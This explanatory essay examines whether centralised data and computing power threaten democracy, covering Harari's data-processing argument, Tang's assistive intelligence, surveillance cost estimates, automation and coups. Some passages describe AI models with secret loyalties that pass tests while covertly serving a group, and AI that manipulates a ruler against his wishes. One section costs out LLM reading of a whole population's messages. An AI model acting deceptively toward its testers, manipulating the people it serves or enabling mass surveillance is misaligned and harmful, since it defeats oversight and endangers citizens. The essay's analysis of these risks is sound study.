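# Centralised data and computing power as a threat to the balance of power, and whether democratic institutions can counter it

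## What data, computing power and balance of power mean here

Developers need large amounts of data and many specialised chips to build artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Few organisations can afford that many chips, and some of those that can also hold detailed records on millions of people. Political writers have therefore asked how AI affects the balance of power, a state in which others can stop any person or body from acting.

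The historian Yuval Noah Harari has done much to popularise the view that AI gives an advantage to whoever gathers the most data and computing power in one place, and so favours authoritarian governments over democracies. A related argument is that AI could help a small group inside a democracy seize power. Audrey Tang, a programmer who was Taiwan's first digital minister from 2016 to 2024, argues instead that open societies notice problems sooner and can fix them as fast as they appear. The disagreement is about how likely these outcomes are. In a public conversation with Tang in June 2020, which Barmé (2020) reprinted in *Viral Alarm*, Harari called a new totalitarianism a big danger but not an inevitable one.

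### Data and compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute", as the three technical inputs to an AI system. Compute processes the data, and algorithms determine which operations it performs. Skilled people have to put the three together.

Training means building a model from data. The model is a network of simple processing units, and numbers called weights set the strength of the connections between them. The developer feeds examples through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce errors in the output. Over many rounds, the network comes to reflect patterns in the examples. The compute required depends on the number of weights, the volume of data, and how many times the developer passes the same data through the network. A company starting from scratch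 must now spend hundreds of millions of dollars on data, specialists and compute to build a leading system, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts.

Inference is running the finished model on new material to answer a question or carry out a task. Once a developer has trained a model, it can run many copies, and the supply of chips limits how many can work at the same time. The supply of chips also increasingly affects how well they work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* traces much of the recent progress to refinements after the initial training and to extra compute at the time of use, which lets a model work through intermediate steps before it answers. A government that obtained a copy of an excellent model but had few chips could not run it over the records of a whole population.

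In this debate, "data" means both training data and personal records. Training data teaches a model general patterns, and developers take much of it from the public internet, where rivals can find the same pages. Personal records, such as where a phone has been or what its owner bought and wrote, matter most at inference, when somebody runs a trained model on them to find or judge a particular person. Nobody can download a tax office's files or a social network's private messages from the open web, so whoever holds them may have an advantage that competitors could not get from any amount of public text.

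Sastry and colleagues single out compute because it is the easiest of the three inputs to withhold. People can copy data, algorithms and trained models at almost no cost, and many people can use them at once. Chips are physical objects, so sellers can refuse to supply them and inspectors can count them. Thousands of chips in one data centre also draw enough electricity for outsiders to notice. A lead in trained models is harder to keep. Anthropic and OpenAI, two American AI companies, allege that Chinese laboratories have used fraudulent accounts to question their models on a large scale and have trained competing models on the answers. In its *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), written for Congress, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission lists this practice as "adversarial distillation".

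Sastry and colleagues note that specialised AI systems have done impressive work in some fields with far less compute than the most capable general models use. They name military applications among the small-scale uses that could still pose major risks.

### Who holds them

The hardware depends on a few companies. Nvidia designs AI chips but has other firms make them, including Taiwan's TSMC, the largest contract chip manufacturer. Making the most advanced chips requires machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only company that produces these machines.

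Most of the finished chips go to hyperscalers, the few companies that own the largest cloud data centres. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimated that five American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70% of the world's AI compute. All but Meta rent part of their compute to other companies, including frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and a smaller cloud company, CoreWeave; Anthropic rents from Google and Amazon. The roles overlap, since Google designs its own chips, owns data centres and trains frontier models, so it both supplies Anthropic and competes with it.

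A developer can keep a model closed, so that outsiders can use it only through the company's own service, or it can publish the model's weights. Anyone with enough hardware can run an open-weight model, and the developer cannot withdraw it.

Governments pay for chip factories, forbid exports to rivals and subsidise compute for researchers outside the big companies. They also buy AI for their own use, including surveillance. Citizens supply much of the data and use the finished products. Where elections are free, they also choose the people who write the rules.

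### Four balances of power

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, describe power as flowing among people, the state and enterprises, and they add certain AI systems as a fourth actor. Their claim is about the effects of such systems and leaves open whether a machine could be a person. The dispute over concentration is mostly about the humans who control the machines, and participants tend to conflate four balances of power that can change independently.

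Citizens hold a state in check by voting, publishing, organising and, as a last resort, refusing to cooperate. They have also been protected by the practical limits of surveillance. As Harari remarked to Tang, no secret police ever had enough agents to follow everybody or enough analysts to read the reports. A government that combined phone locations, payments and messages and analysed them with a model might identify the organisers of a protest before it took place. Tang describes this balance in terms of who can see whom. In a 2025 interview on archive.tw, which hosts transcripts of Tang's conversations, Tang contrasted a government that makes itself transparent to the people, as in Taiwan, with one that makes the people transparent to itself, as in China.

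Within a state, the legislature, the executive and the courts check one another. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues observe that public agencies increasingly rely on AI to generate, interpret and carry out policy, while the standards of judicial review still presuppose a human official who can give reasons. A welfare ministry might, for example, stop payments because of a model's score. If only the ministry has the model, the records and the chips, a judge or a parliamentary committee cannot rerun the decision to see what produced it, and has to rely on the ministry's account.

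According to Tang, Taiwan's elections strained the balance between states and companies. The Control Yuan, an independent branch of Taiwan's government, publishes campaign donations and spending as raw data. In the 2018 mayoral races, open-government campaigners found that the figures left out social media advertising, so only the platforms knew who had paid for it. Before the next presidential election, Taiwan told the companies to either publish their political advertisements in real time or carry none. Facebook opened its records, while Google and Twitter stopped running such advertisements during the election. Taiwan did this without passing a law, relying instead on the threat of public disapproval. Governments can also strain the balance by pressing a company to hand over its users' data or cut off a critic.

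Finally, countries check each other. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China. Epoch AI estimated Chinese companies' share of the world's AI compute at just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad. A country with few chips of its own has to rent computing power from foreign companies, and a foreign government might order them to stop providing it. Tang argued in an interview with the AI Now Institute ahead of the 2026 AI summit in India that buying servers does not end this dependence. If Silicon Valley or Beijing still controls the model and the rules for running it, Tang said, the country has merely "distributed the terminals" of a central authority.

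A policy can steady one of these balances while upsetting another. Sastry and colleagues discuss a joint AI "megaproject" as one way of directing compute. If several countries ran one together, it might keep any of them from pulling ahead, but a single management that no national parliament controlled would then run the world's most capable systems. Evidence about one balance may also not apply to another. Epoch AI's ownership figures bear directly on companies and countries, but they are a poor guide to whether a police force can watch a town, since old records and modest hardware may be enough for that.

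### Authoritarian and assistive intelligence

Tang distinguishes authoritarian intelligence from its opposite, assistive intelligence. In archive.tw's *Conversation with Richard Danzig* (2021), a talk with a former US Secretary of the Navy, Tang spoke of places where authoritarian intelligence is the norm, "where people enslave other people through AI". Tang explained assistive intelligence with the example of glasses, which serve the wearer's interest in seeing better and display no pop-up advertisements. If they break, the wearer can fix them or go to a nearby shop without paying astronomical licence fees. In later remarks on archive.tw, Tang added that assistive technology is transparent and that its user can correct it when it shows bias.

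Another transcript on archive.tw defines authoritarian intelligence more broadly, as AI "that makes decisions on behalf of people". Tang's example is the social media feed. People who followed the same accounts once saw the same posts, but then platforms introduced software that picked posts for each user and rewarded whatever made people angry. A commercial feed in a free country enslaves nobody, yet it is authoritarian under this broader definition. The definition excludes a police database that only informs an officer's decision, even though the police can use it to keep a population down. Taken together, Tang's remarks define AI as authoritarian if it decides for people or if somebody uses it to control them, and as assistive if it serves people who can inspect and correct it.

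Neither term names a type of government, since a democracy can buy and run authoritarian intelligence. Tang told Danzig that democracies were tending to become more authoritarian in response to the pandemic and to misinformation. By December 2025, Tang was drawing the contrast with a commercial danger instead, "addictive intelligence that lures people in" (Free Malaysia Today, *AI can help shore up democracy, argues Taiwanese cyber ambassador*, 2025).

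Concentrated computing power matters here because it affects who can correct a model. In the 2025 interview, Tang compared large rented models to the mainframe era, when only governments and big enterprises could afford a computer and everybody else shared time on it. Tang's counterexample is R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. An American company, Perplexity, took the published weights, trained out much of the censorship, including the refusal to discuss Tiananmen Square, and released the result for others to use. This is repair in Tang's sense, though it took a company with the skill and the chips. Inspection, the other half of the definition, is harder to achieve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the inner workings of models as poorly understood, so publishing the weights does not make a model as easy to check as a pair of glasses, whose wearer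 can tell at once that something is wrong.

### What countering could mean

Democratic institutions are elections, legislatures, courts, regulators, a free press, and citizens' groups free to organise. People who say these institutions can "counter" concentrated AI power may mean any of three things.

One is prevention, which means keeping data and chips from becoming concentrated in a few hands. A competition authority might block a merger, a government might pay for compute that universities and small firms can use, or developers might publish their weights. The measure of success is how ownership is distributed.

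Restraint limits what the owners of data and computing power can do without changing who owns them. A court can forbid a search of personal records, and a regulator can require cloud companies to report very large training runs. Under a proposal that Sastry and colleagues examine, a risky run could go ahead only if several parties agreed to it. The features that make chips easy to withhold also make them a convenient means of enforcing such rules, but they make control over chips worth seizing too. Sastry and colleagues count the centralisation of power among the risks of governing AI through compute, so a body that decides who gets chips needs someone able to overrule it.

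Repair comes after the harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "societal resilience" for the capacity to absorb shocks and recover from them, which is needed because safeguards will sometimes fail. Tang's argument depends largely on the speed of repair. In a conversation with the technology critic Tristan Harris, published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, Tang proposed measuring the time between when a harm surfaces and when it is mitigated, much as security specialists track how quickly a software company fixes a reported flaw. For a law or a court order, the equivalent is the time from public notice of the harm until a remedy is in force.

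Harris asked in reply what happens when the harm is more structural. The question exposes a weakness in relying on repair to counter concentrated power. A fraudulent advertisement leaves the courts and the press intact, so they can deal with it next month if they miss it today. But if a group uses AI to take over the courts and the press, the people who would have repaired the damage can no longer do so. Tang made the same point about authoritarian rule in the 2025 interview, saying that when very few people hold the power to decide, the damage from a wrong decision "cannot be corrected". Fast repair can therefore protect a democracy only while some restraint on the powerful is already in place.

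## The argument that AI removes the old weakness of central rule

Twentieth-century dictatorships collected a great deal of information and often used it badly. In *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, an essay for *The Atlantic* adapted from his book *21 Lessons for the 21st Century*, Harari (2018) treated democracy and dictatorship as two ways of processing data. He explained the dictatorships' failure and suggested that AI is removing its cause.

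### Two ways of processing data

A democracy spreads information and decisions across many people and institutions, while a dictatorship concentrates them in one place. With twentieth-century technology, nobody at the centre could process all the information fast enough to decide well. Harari calls this one reason why the Soviet Union made far worse decisions than the United States and why its economy lagged so far behind.

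Computers that can process such volumes of information would remove the handicap. In the TED talk *Why fascism is so tempting*, Harari says the inefficiency of central processing is "not a law of nature". He suggests that centralised systems might even overtake dispersed ones, because machine learning works better when it has more information to analyse. The old weakness of authoritarian regimes might then become their decisive strength. In his example, a database that ignored privacy and held everything about a billion people would produce much better algorithms than one that respected privacy and held partial information on a million. Similarly, a government that forced all its citizens to give up their DNA and medical records would gain an immense advantage in medical research.

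The billion-person example mixes the number of people with the completeness of their records, and the two have different effects. The typical error in an average estimated from a random sample of n people is proportional to 1/√n, so going from a million people to a billion cuts the error by a factor of about 32. But the estimate from a million was already precise enough for most purposes. The extra people matter more for studying rare events, since a disease that strikes one person in a million would appear about once in the small database and about a thousand times in the large one. Completeness may matter even more, because a researcher can link a gene to a drug's side effects only if the same person's DNA and prescriptions are both on file. More records do not correct systematic errors, such as those caused by citizens lying to officials.

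Population size also has little to do with the type of government. India is a democracy with more than a billion people, and most dictatorships are far smaller. A dictatorship's advantage would have to come from its power to compel people to hand over their records.

Companies can gather data without that power. When TED's Chris Anderson asked about corporations that control everyone's data, Harari replied that they differ little from governments, because whoever controls the data "is the real government". Anderson objected that customers can abandon a company more easily than citizens can overthrow a state. Harari accepted this in theory but thought leaving would be extremely difficult in practice once a company can manipulate people's deepest desires without their noticing. That reply depends on a claim about manipulation that goes well beyond saying pooled data makes better algorithms.

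### What Harari changed in *Nexus* and later talks

Harari's book *Nexus* (2024) retells history as a series of information networks. According to Barcelona City Council's review, *Nexus* (2025), Harari describes democracies as networks in which legislatures, courts, the press and universities check one another and correct mistakes, while totalitarian regimes pass everything through a single hub. On this account, central rule has been weak because the hub could not handle all the information and nobody outside it could correct its errors. AI helps the hub handle the volume, but the hub can still make mistakes, and its subjects may be no freer to point them out.

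In *AI is not all good news for dictators*, a Spotmedia interview about the book, Harari repeated that replacing Soviet-style officials with AIs might make centralised networks superior. But he added that autocrats have always had most to fear from their own subordinates, and that one who gives AIs too much power could become their puppet. An AI that learned to manipulate an American president might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors and the media, while in a dictatorship it would need to manipulate "just a single paranoid individual". *Will AI shape our political future*, Deccan Herald's review of the book, therefore calls the concentration of information a mixed bag for totalitarian regimes.

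This is a large change from 2018, when Harari wrote that people should fear AI because it would probably always obey its human masters. In October 2026 he told the journalist Maria Ressa that AIs "are agents, not tools" (The Nerve, *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI*, 2026). Obedient AI strengthens whoever commands it, whereas disobedient AI can capture a dictatorship more easily than a democracy, although the dictator's subjects would gain little from being ruled by AI instead.

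The reviewer for Barcelona City Council objects that Harari credits AI with an agency it does not have, since AI depends on goals that people set. This is a weak answer to the puppet scenario, because a system can pursue a goal its owner chose and still take steps the owner would have forbidden. It does not answer the 2018 argument at all, because a dictator would want a tool that does only what its owner wants.

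Harari's recent talks also give more attention to the balance between countries. In *The next 50 years*, he points out that Rome could not move Egypt's wheat fields to Italy, and Britain could not move Iraq's oil fields to Yorkshire, so some power always stayed in the provinces. But one or two countries, he says, could hold all the world's information and the code that runs everything else. They could also keep a "kill switch" for the networked AI systems they supply, whereas Queen Victoria could not disable from London the rifles British merchants had sold in Afghanistan. Harari cites restrictions on the Starlink satellite service during the war in Ukraine as an early example. In November 2026, K-News' *Харари* (2026) reported on a talk he gave in Prague under a headline about a coming era of "digital vassal states".

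This version of the argument does not require central processing to produce better decisions. A badly run country could still switch off its customers' systems, and a democracy could do it as easily as a dictatorship.

### The secret police's staffing problem

Harari's argument about surveillance is separate too, because a government can run its economy badly and still be good at catching its opponents. In the conversation with Tang that Barmé reprinted, Harari said that sensors, cameras and microphones can now do the work of the agents that Stalin's police lacked, and machine learning can do the work of the analysts.

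Harari later told Spotmedia that Romania's secret police, the Securitate, had about 40,000 agents and 400,000 civilian informers at its height, and that the dictator Nicolae Ceauşescu still could not keep track of everyone all the time. His present-day example is Iran, where cameras with facial recognition identify women who drive without a hijab and the authorities may confiscate their cars. He sees the same change in analysis outside policing. Keio University X Dignity Center's *Special Talk Event with Prof. Yuval Noah Harari* (2025) records him saying in Tokyo that military officers used to spend days working out where to bomb, and that AI now picks targets in seconds.

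A rough calculation shows how large the Securitate's problem was. Romania had about 23 million people in the late 1980s. If each had owned a modern phone and written 2,250 words a day in messages, emails and posts, which is probably a generous estimate, an officer reading 250 words a minute would have needed nine minutes per person. Each of the 40,000 agents would have had 575 people to cover, or about 86 hours of reading a day. Reading everything would have taken about 430,000 people working eight-hour shifts without a day off, nearly as many as all the agents and informers combined.

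A language model could do the reading instead. Companies that sell access to models charge by the token, a fragment of text, and three English words make roughly four tokens. One person's daily writing comes to 3,000 tokens. The model's instructions, its notes on that person from earlier days and a short verdict add 1,000 more. At 4,000 tokens per person, the model handles 92 billion tokens a day for the whole population. This calculation assumes that every token costs the same. A more intrusive government might also record speech, which would add 20,000 tokens per person each day if each person speaks 15,000 words.

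Small models cost much less to use than leading ones, so the table gives the annual bill at three assumed prices.

| Assumed price per million tokens | Written messages only | Written messages and speech |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $3.4 million | $20 million |
| $1 | $34 million | $200 million |
| $10 | $340 million | $2 billion |

At the middle price, reading everyone's written messages would cost about $1.46 per inhabitant per year. That is about $840 for each of the Securitate's 40,000 agents, far less than a police officer in Romania earns in a year today. Even at the highest price, it would cost about $8,400 per agent.

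Such a programme would have cost much more a few years ago. *Artificial Intelligence markets*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), reports that a quality-adjusted index of what users pay for language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. A reading job that cost $34 million at the end of that period would therefore have cost close to $170 million at the start, for the same quality and number of tokens. However, the OECD warns that AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, can raise token usage by orders of magnitude. A model that looked up each suspect's friends and compared their stories would cost far more than one that read each person's messages once.

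The estimate covers only reading and assumes that the government already has the text. Encryption hides many private messages from everyone but the sender and receiver, so the police would have to break into people's phones or force companies to weaken the encryption. Cameras, microphones, storage and transcription all cost extra. People who know that a machine reads everything may also stop writing down what they think. Informers could attend meetings where nobody took notes, and people kept quiet for fear that any neighbour might be an informer.

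Mistakes could bring the staffing problem back. If the model wrongly flagged just 1% of the population each day, it would produce 230,000 false alarms, or nearly six for every agent. The government could ignore most of them, or it could punish people without checking. Harari himself describes a case from October 2017 in which a Palestinian labourer posted a photograph of himself beside a bulldozer, captioned "Good morning". Facebook's translation software rendered the greeting as "Hurt them", and Israeli security forces arrested him before they discovered the error. A government that only wants to frighten people might tolerate many such arrests, but one that wants to find the real organisers of a protest cannot let its officers spend so much time on false alarms.

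The bulldozer case comes from the West Bank, where Harari says that surveillance allows surprisingly few Israeli soldiers to control about 2.5 million Palestinians. Israel holds competitive elections, so elected governments can also use surveillance that needs few people. Reading messages takes little labour, but soldiers still have to make the arrests. Finding out whether surveillance keeps a government in power requires studies of countries such as China.

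### Why Harari thinks the outcome is open

Harari rejects technological determinism. In the conversation with Tang, he gave the example of Korea, where people with the same history and culture used the same technology to build completely different regimes in the North and the South. According to Barmé's transcript, he also told Tang that the right actions could prevent a digital dictatorship, and named Taiwan's as an example. Carole Cadwalladr, who hosted the 2026 conversation for The Nerve, summed up Harari and Ressa's message as "nothing is inevitable".

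Harari's remedy in 2018 was to regulate the ownership of data. He considered letting governments nationalise it, which would curb the big corporations, but he doubted that people would be better off under governments with too much power. He also admitted that data is much harder to regulate than land or factories, because anyone can copy it and move it at the speed of light. He ended the essay with two tasks: keep too much data from collecting in too few hands, and keep distributed processing more efficient than centralised processing. In the TED talk, he gave the same tasks to engineers but asked only that distributed processing be "at least as efficient" as centralised processing. He said everyone else should learn their own weaknesses so that those who control the data cannot exploit them.

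The two tasks can conflict. If pooled data makes better algorithms, a democracy that breaks up its databases will fall behind a rival that keeps its own intact. Limits on data therefore help only if distributed methods can do the same work. Tang gave Barmé's readers a small example, a Taiwanese contact-tracing tool called Logboard. It kept each user's movements and symptoms on the user's own phone and created a one-time link when a medical officer needed them, so the health service could trace an infection without a central file on everyone. But tracing one person's contacts is much easier to distribute than training a large model, and Tang gave no measurements comparing Logboard with a central system.

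The remedy also barely addresses computing power. In 2018 Harari expected data to become the most important asset. *AI Will Help Create New Empires*, a more recent report from Dengi.ua, describes him as placing the infrastructure that runs AI alongside data. This matters for policy because chips are much easier to withhold than data.

Harari recommends that countries outside the United States and China cooperate. In The Week's *India can't afford to leave AI to Chinese or Americans* (2025), he advises India to pool research money and agree on rules with the European Union, Brazil, Australia and its South Asian neighbours. That would create another centre of AI development, but several governments would control it.

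### What the argument has to assume

Harari's conclusions depend on several claims that could turn out to be false independently of one another:

1. Central rule performed badly mainly because there was too much information to process. If the economist Friedrich Hayek was right that much useful knowledge never reaches the centre, faster computers will not supply it.
2. Pooling records leads to better decisions by a government, and not merely to more accurate predictions about individuals.
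3. Dictatorships can pool more useful data than democracies and the companies in them, and can obtain enough chips to process it.
4. AI systems do what the ruler wants and report bad news accurately.
5. Automated surveillance finds real opponents among the false alarms, and finding them helps a government to stay in power.
6. Courts, legislatures and voters in a democracy cannot stop a government or company that has gathered the data from using it against them.

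The surveillance argument can hold even if AI does not help governments make better decisions. A government with enough data, chips and loyal officers can find its opponents while still making poor decisions about everything else.

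## The argument that AI lets rulers do without other people's cooperation

Rulers can use surveillance to find their opponents, but they still need officers to make the arrests. Officers can refuse, as can soldiers ordered to fire on a crowd, officials who process the paperwork, and workers whose taxes fund the government. Rulers have always had to keep enough of these people on their side. If AI and robots did these people's work, whoever controlled the chips and the models could rule without their consent.

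### Why elites accepted democracy

Ben Garfinkel (2021), in *Is democracy a fad?*, starts from how rare democracy has been. States first appeared about five thousand years ago, and nearly all of them were dictatorships until the last two centuries. He explains the change with a theory by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. Elites resist democracy because voters may choose policies that hurt them. They give way when they have less to fear from those policies, or more to fear from a revolt. In simplified form, elites concede when

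D < S + pL

where D is what they expect to lose to voters, S is the cost of suppressing protest, p is the chance that a revolt succeeds anyway, and L is what they would lose if it did.

Industrialisation lowered D. A government can divide a landed estate among farmers far more easily than a car factory, and a manufacturer can threaten to build the next factory elsewhere. Owners also gained from some things voters wanted, such as schools that turned out educated workers. Meanwhile, the right-hand side grew because people in cities could gather quickly, states armed large numbers of ordinary men, and unrest in one place could halt factories elsewhere that relied on parts made there.

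Full automation would reverse most of this. Owners would gain nothing from educating people they did not employ, and a large population living on welfare payments might demand far more redistribution, so D would rise. Machines that suppressed protests would lower S and p, and strikes would have no effect. Garfinkel therefore places democracy in a "valley" between industrialisation and widespread automation. He estimated an 80% chance that a substantially smaller share of people will live in democracies a thousand years from now, though he later warned against taking the figure too seriously. One reader objected that he had not checked how often two-century trends reverse.

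The recent record is more reassuring. *Is democracy in danger?* (Treisman, 2021) estimates from historical data that the risk of democratic breakdown in the United States is extremely low. *Why Democracies Survive* (2022), which covers 1920 to 2019, attributes democratic survival to economic development and competition between parties. But throughout that century rich countries needed their workers. If wealth protects democracy because a rich economy depends on people who can withdraw their labour, automation could make a country richer while removing that protection. Party competition might survive automation better, since politicians would still want to defeat one another.

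Acemoglu expects democracy to be in trouble well before machines can do everything. He told Fortune (2026) that if the country keeps destroying jobs and creating inequality, "U.S. democracy is not going to survive". Whether AI will destroy that many jobs is still disputed. In *The AI Labor Debate*, Tawil (2026) writes that AI could hollow out jobs, reshape them gradually, create new ones, or do all three at once.

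### Coups that need fewer people

While Garfinkel considered a timescale of centuries, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined a nearer danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought. Coup plotters normally have to recruit many people, any of whom may refuse and raise the alarm.

Suppose each person recruited to a plot has a 1% chance of refusing and warning others, whatever the rest do. The chance that none of n recruits gives the plot away is then 0.99ⁿ, which is about 90% for 10 recruits, 61% for 50 and 0.004% for 1,000. Real soldiers watch what their comrades do, so their choices are not independent, and some plots survive a warning. Still, a plot that needs ten people is much safer for the plotters than one that needs a thousand.

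AI systems could replace most of the people a ruler would otherwise have to recruit. Whoever trains a model largely determines in advance whether it will carry out an order. Copies of the model share the same weights, so if one copy obeys, the others probably will too.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar name three risk factors. The first is that leaders could replace staff with AI systems openly loyal to them personally. The second is secret loyalty, where somebody trains a model to behave normally in tests while covertly serving a particular person or group. The third is exclusive access, where a few people control AI that is far better than anyone else's at tasks such as planning, persuasion or hacking.

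Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, explains how such a gap might open. Companies already use some models without releasing them. If a company's AI could do AI research, each model would help build a better one, and a small lead might grow quickly. The company would also need enough chips to run many copies of its best model.

Hadshar concedes that mature democracies almost never have coups and that armies will hopefully be careful about autonomous weapons. But she argues that fear of a rival could make them rush, and that even rigorous tests might miss a secret loyalty. A coup may also need little force. In several past coups, a few battalions took power by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene.

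### Governments that no longer need taxpayers

*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, argues that citizens could lose their influence over a government even if nobody seizes power. It starts from the "resource curse", the idea that governments with plenty of oil or minerals neglect their people. A state that taxes wages has a reason to pay for schools, roads and honest courts, because these help people earn more, while a ruler who sells oil gets money without them. If AI companies came to provide most tax revenue, a government would likewise gain little by investing in its citizens.

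Drago proposes watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country and 6.5% in the United States. He thinks the curse will have taken hold once governments' sources of revenue resemble an oil producer's. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the same comparison to argue for taxing AI use now, while governments still have a reason to care.

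The oil evidence is weaker than these writers suggest. *Token Taxes* lists Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as places where most citizens live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Oman. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both had autocratic rulers and resource income of slightly over $8,000 per head. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog argue that such rulers spend according to the threats they see to their own survival. Their argument makes the outlook for AI worse, because a ruler with automated police would have less need to buy off the population.

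Scholars also disagree about whether oil causes bad government. The Natural Resource Governance Institute, a nonprofit, says that countries rich in oil, gas and minerals are generally more authoritarian and more prone to conflict. But the causation could run the other way. Victor Menaldo argues that states with bad institutions fall back on drilling because they never built a modern economy, and that oil has on the whole helped them develop. *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, a survey of the research, describes large differences between regions and substantial evidence that there is no political curse. It attributes much of the disagreement to measurement error and to the difficulty of accounting for why some countries become oil producers and others don't.

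If institutions matter most, the United States may turn out more like Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil. AI also differs from oil in that a model can lose its value when a rival releases a better one, whereas oil in the ground keeps much of its value when a neighbour strikes oil. Even the richest oil ruler needs human soldiers, so the oil states show at most what happens when a government stops depending on taxpayers. AI might free a government from depending on soldiers as well.

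### Carvalho's worst case

Jean-Paul Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, links the economic steps into a single story in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025). His essay contains no formal model, and he presents the outcome as an unlikely catastrophe. He assumes that AI matches people at most mental work, robots take over physical work, and competition with China and a need for growth keep governments from slowing down. In the main version, he also assumes that leading systems remain expensive to build.

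Governments then exempt AI companies from rules on land, energy and data, and later fund and guard them as security assets. With state backing, the companies can raise money cheaply and buy up suppliers and customers. Once a firm has dismissed its staff and rebuilt its operations around a model, the model's owner can also raise the price until it takes most of the firm's profit. As jobs disappear, income tax revenue falls while more people need welfare. The government has to make a deal with the AI companies for the missing money, which gives them a say in how it is spent.

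Carvalho concludes that elites would have no material reason to keep public schools, health care or pensions, or to pay everyone a basic income. Feudal lords, by contrast, needed peasants to grow their food. In the worst case, most people would end up destitute, or the elite would let them die.

He also considers what would happen if advanced AI were cheap, which he thought more likely after DeepSeek released R1. The leading companies could no longer threaten to cut off their customers. But people with capital and connections could still use it to replace workers, who would still lose their bargaining power. Giving everyone access to good models would solve only part of the problem.

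One objection is that owners need customers. Gilles Saint-Paul (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy*, does have a formal model, and in it automation can hurt the owners too. Each consumer buys one unit of each good, starting with the most basic, and gains utility

U = n − c(i, s)

where n is the number of goods bought and c is the cost to person i of acquiring skill s. Production has increasing returns, so a good becomes cheaper to make per unit as more people buy it. For example, a product that costs $1 billion to develop and earns $100 on each sale needs ten million buyers to break even. If AI wipes out the wages of the skilled middle class, many such products lose their market. Saint-Paul (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, The Collapse of the Middle Class, and Oligarchy*, asks whether owners would then pay for a basic income, or even block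 AI, to keep their customers.

Carvalho answers that the rich could stop selling things. A family with a car factory could convert it to make robots, which would grow the family's food and run its household. That might work for food and houses, but it would not work for advanced chips, because no family could replace the worldwide sales that pay for chip factories.

### Elections that stop mattering

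Garfinkel's theory explains why elites might refuse to grant the vote, but not why people who already have it would let anyone take it away. Zershaaneh Qureshi raised this objection with Hadshar in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded in December 2025. Hadshar agreed that Americans would probably keep the vote, but thought it could stop mattering.

In her example, small groups inside the parties choose the candidates with the help of AI systems that favour the big technology companies. Nobody has a job, so candidates compete over who will hand out the most. Voters are getting richer and accept this. Meanwhile, a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment, and shape what people believe.

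Hadshar's written profile describes a similar scenario involving an imaginary company, Apex AI. By 2032, AI companies provide most federal tax revenue, and Apex runs the systems that advise the government. The president proposes to block a merger that would give Apex control of 60% of the compute behind American AI. Apex's systems forecast economic collapse and a Chinese lead if the merger is blocked. Voters ask their personal AI advisers, most of which come from the two merging companies, and are told that the merger is in the national interest. The president's proposal fails without anyone staging a coup.

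Money would also buy more power than it does now. A billionaire today has to find people with the right skills who are willing to do the work, and very large organisations are hard to run. With AI, the billionaire could pay for more chips and run more copies of the system.

Hadshar says the strongest objection is that almost everyone would lose, including many powerful people, so they should unite to prevent it. But they may not see the danger in time. In a 2023 Pew survey that Carvalho cites, 62% of respondents expected AI to have a major effect on workers over twenty years, but only 28% expected a major effect on their own job. *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (2023) describes how, when people think this way, those not yet affected give little help to those already losing work. Some artists saw the flaws in 2022's image generators as a reason to wait and see.

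Hadshar says AI might also strengthen the majority by helping large numbers of people coordinate. She said she would not be very concerned about extreme concentration of power if AI stopped improving, so her case depends on AI eventually doing most or all human work.

### Presidents, companies and foreign powers

A head of state already commands the armed forces by law. He would need military AI that obeys even his illegal orders, and he could try to get it openly by writing that requirement into the contracts. Legislators, judges and the companies that supply the AI would then have a chance to object.

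A company's leaders have no army, but they train the models that an army might use. To abuse that position they would have to act in secret, so the main protection is inspection of the models by government testers or by the outside assessors to whom some companies now give access.

A safeguard against one of the two dangers can worsen the other. Hadshar imagines a well-meaning company that secretly builds in a way to switch off its models if a president misuses them. An audit for secret loyalties would find the switch and remove a check on the president. Government control over the laboratories also makes a company coup harder but gives officials more power to abuse. A company can refuse openly, as in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over the use of its models, but the government can look for another supplier.

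A foreign power could hack a country's military systems or use the kill switch that Harari describes. Carvalho compares such a cut-off to a national strike, because a country that has replaced its office workers with American models could lose that workforce overnight. Its voters and courts would have no authority over the people who ordered the cut-off. He therefore wants other democracies to build their own AI systems.

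Foreign rivals also affect how long a dictatorship might last. Hadshar points out that other countries conquered Nazi Germany and outcompeted the Soviet Union. A single power that dominated the world would have no rivals to do either.

### Whose help a ruler would still need

Even full automation would leave a ruler dependent on some people, though many of them could not stop him quickly by refusing to cooperate. Chipmakers are the clearest example. Carvalho reports that TSMC makes 92% of the world's most advanced processors and Samsung the rest, all with machines from ASML. If these companies refused to supply a dictator, the chips already in his data centres would keep working for years, so a boycott might weaken his rule later but would not stop a coup in progress.

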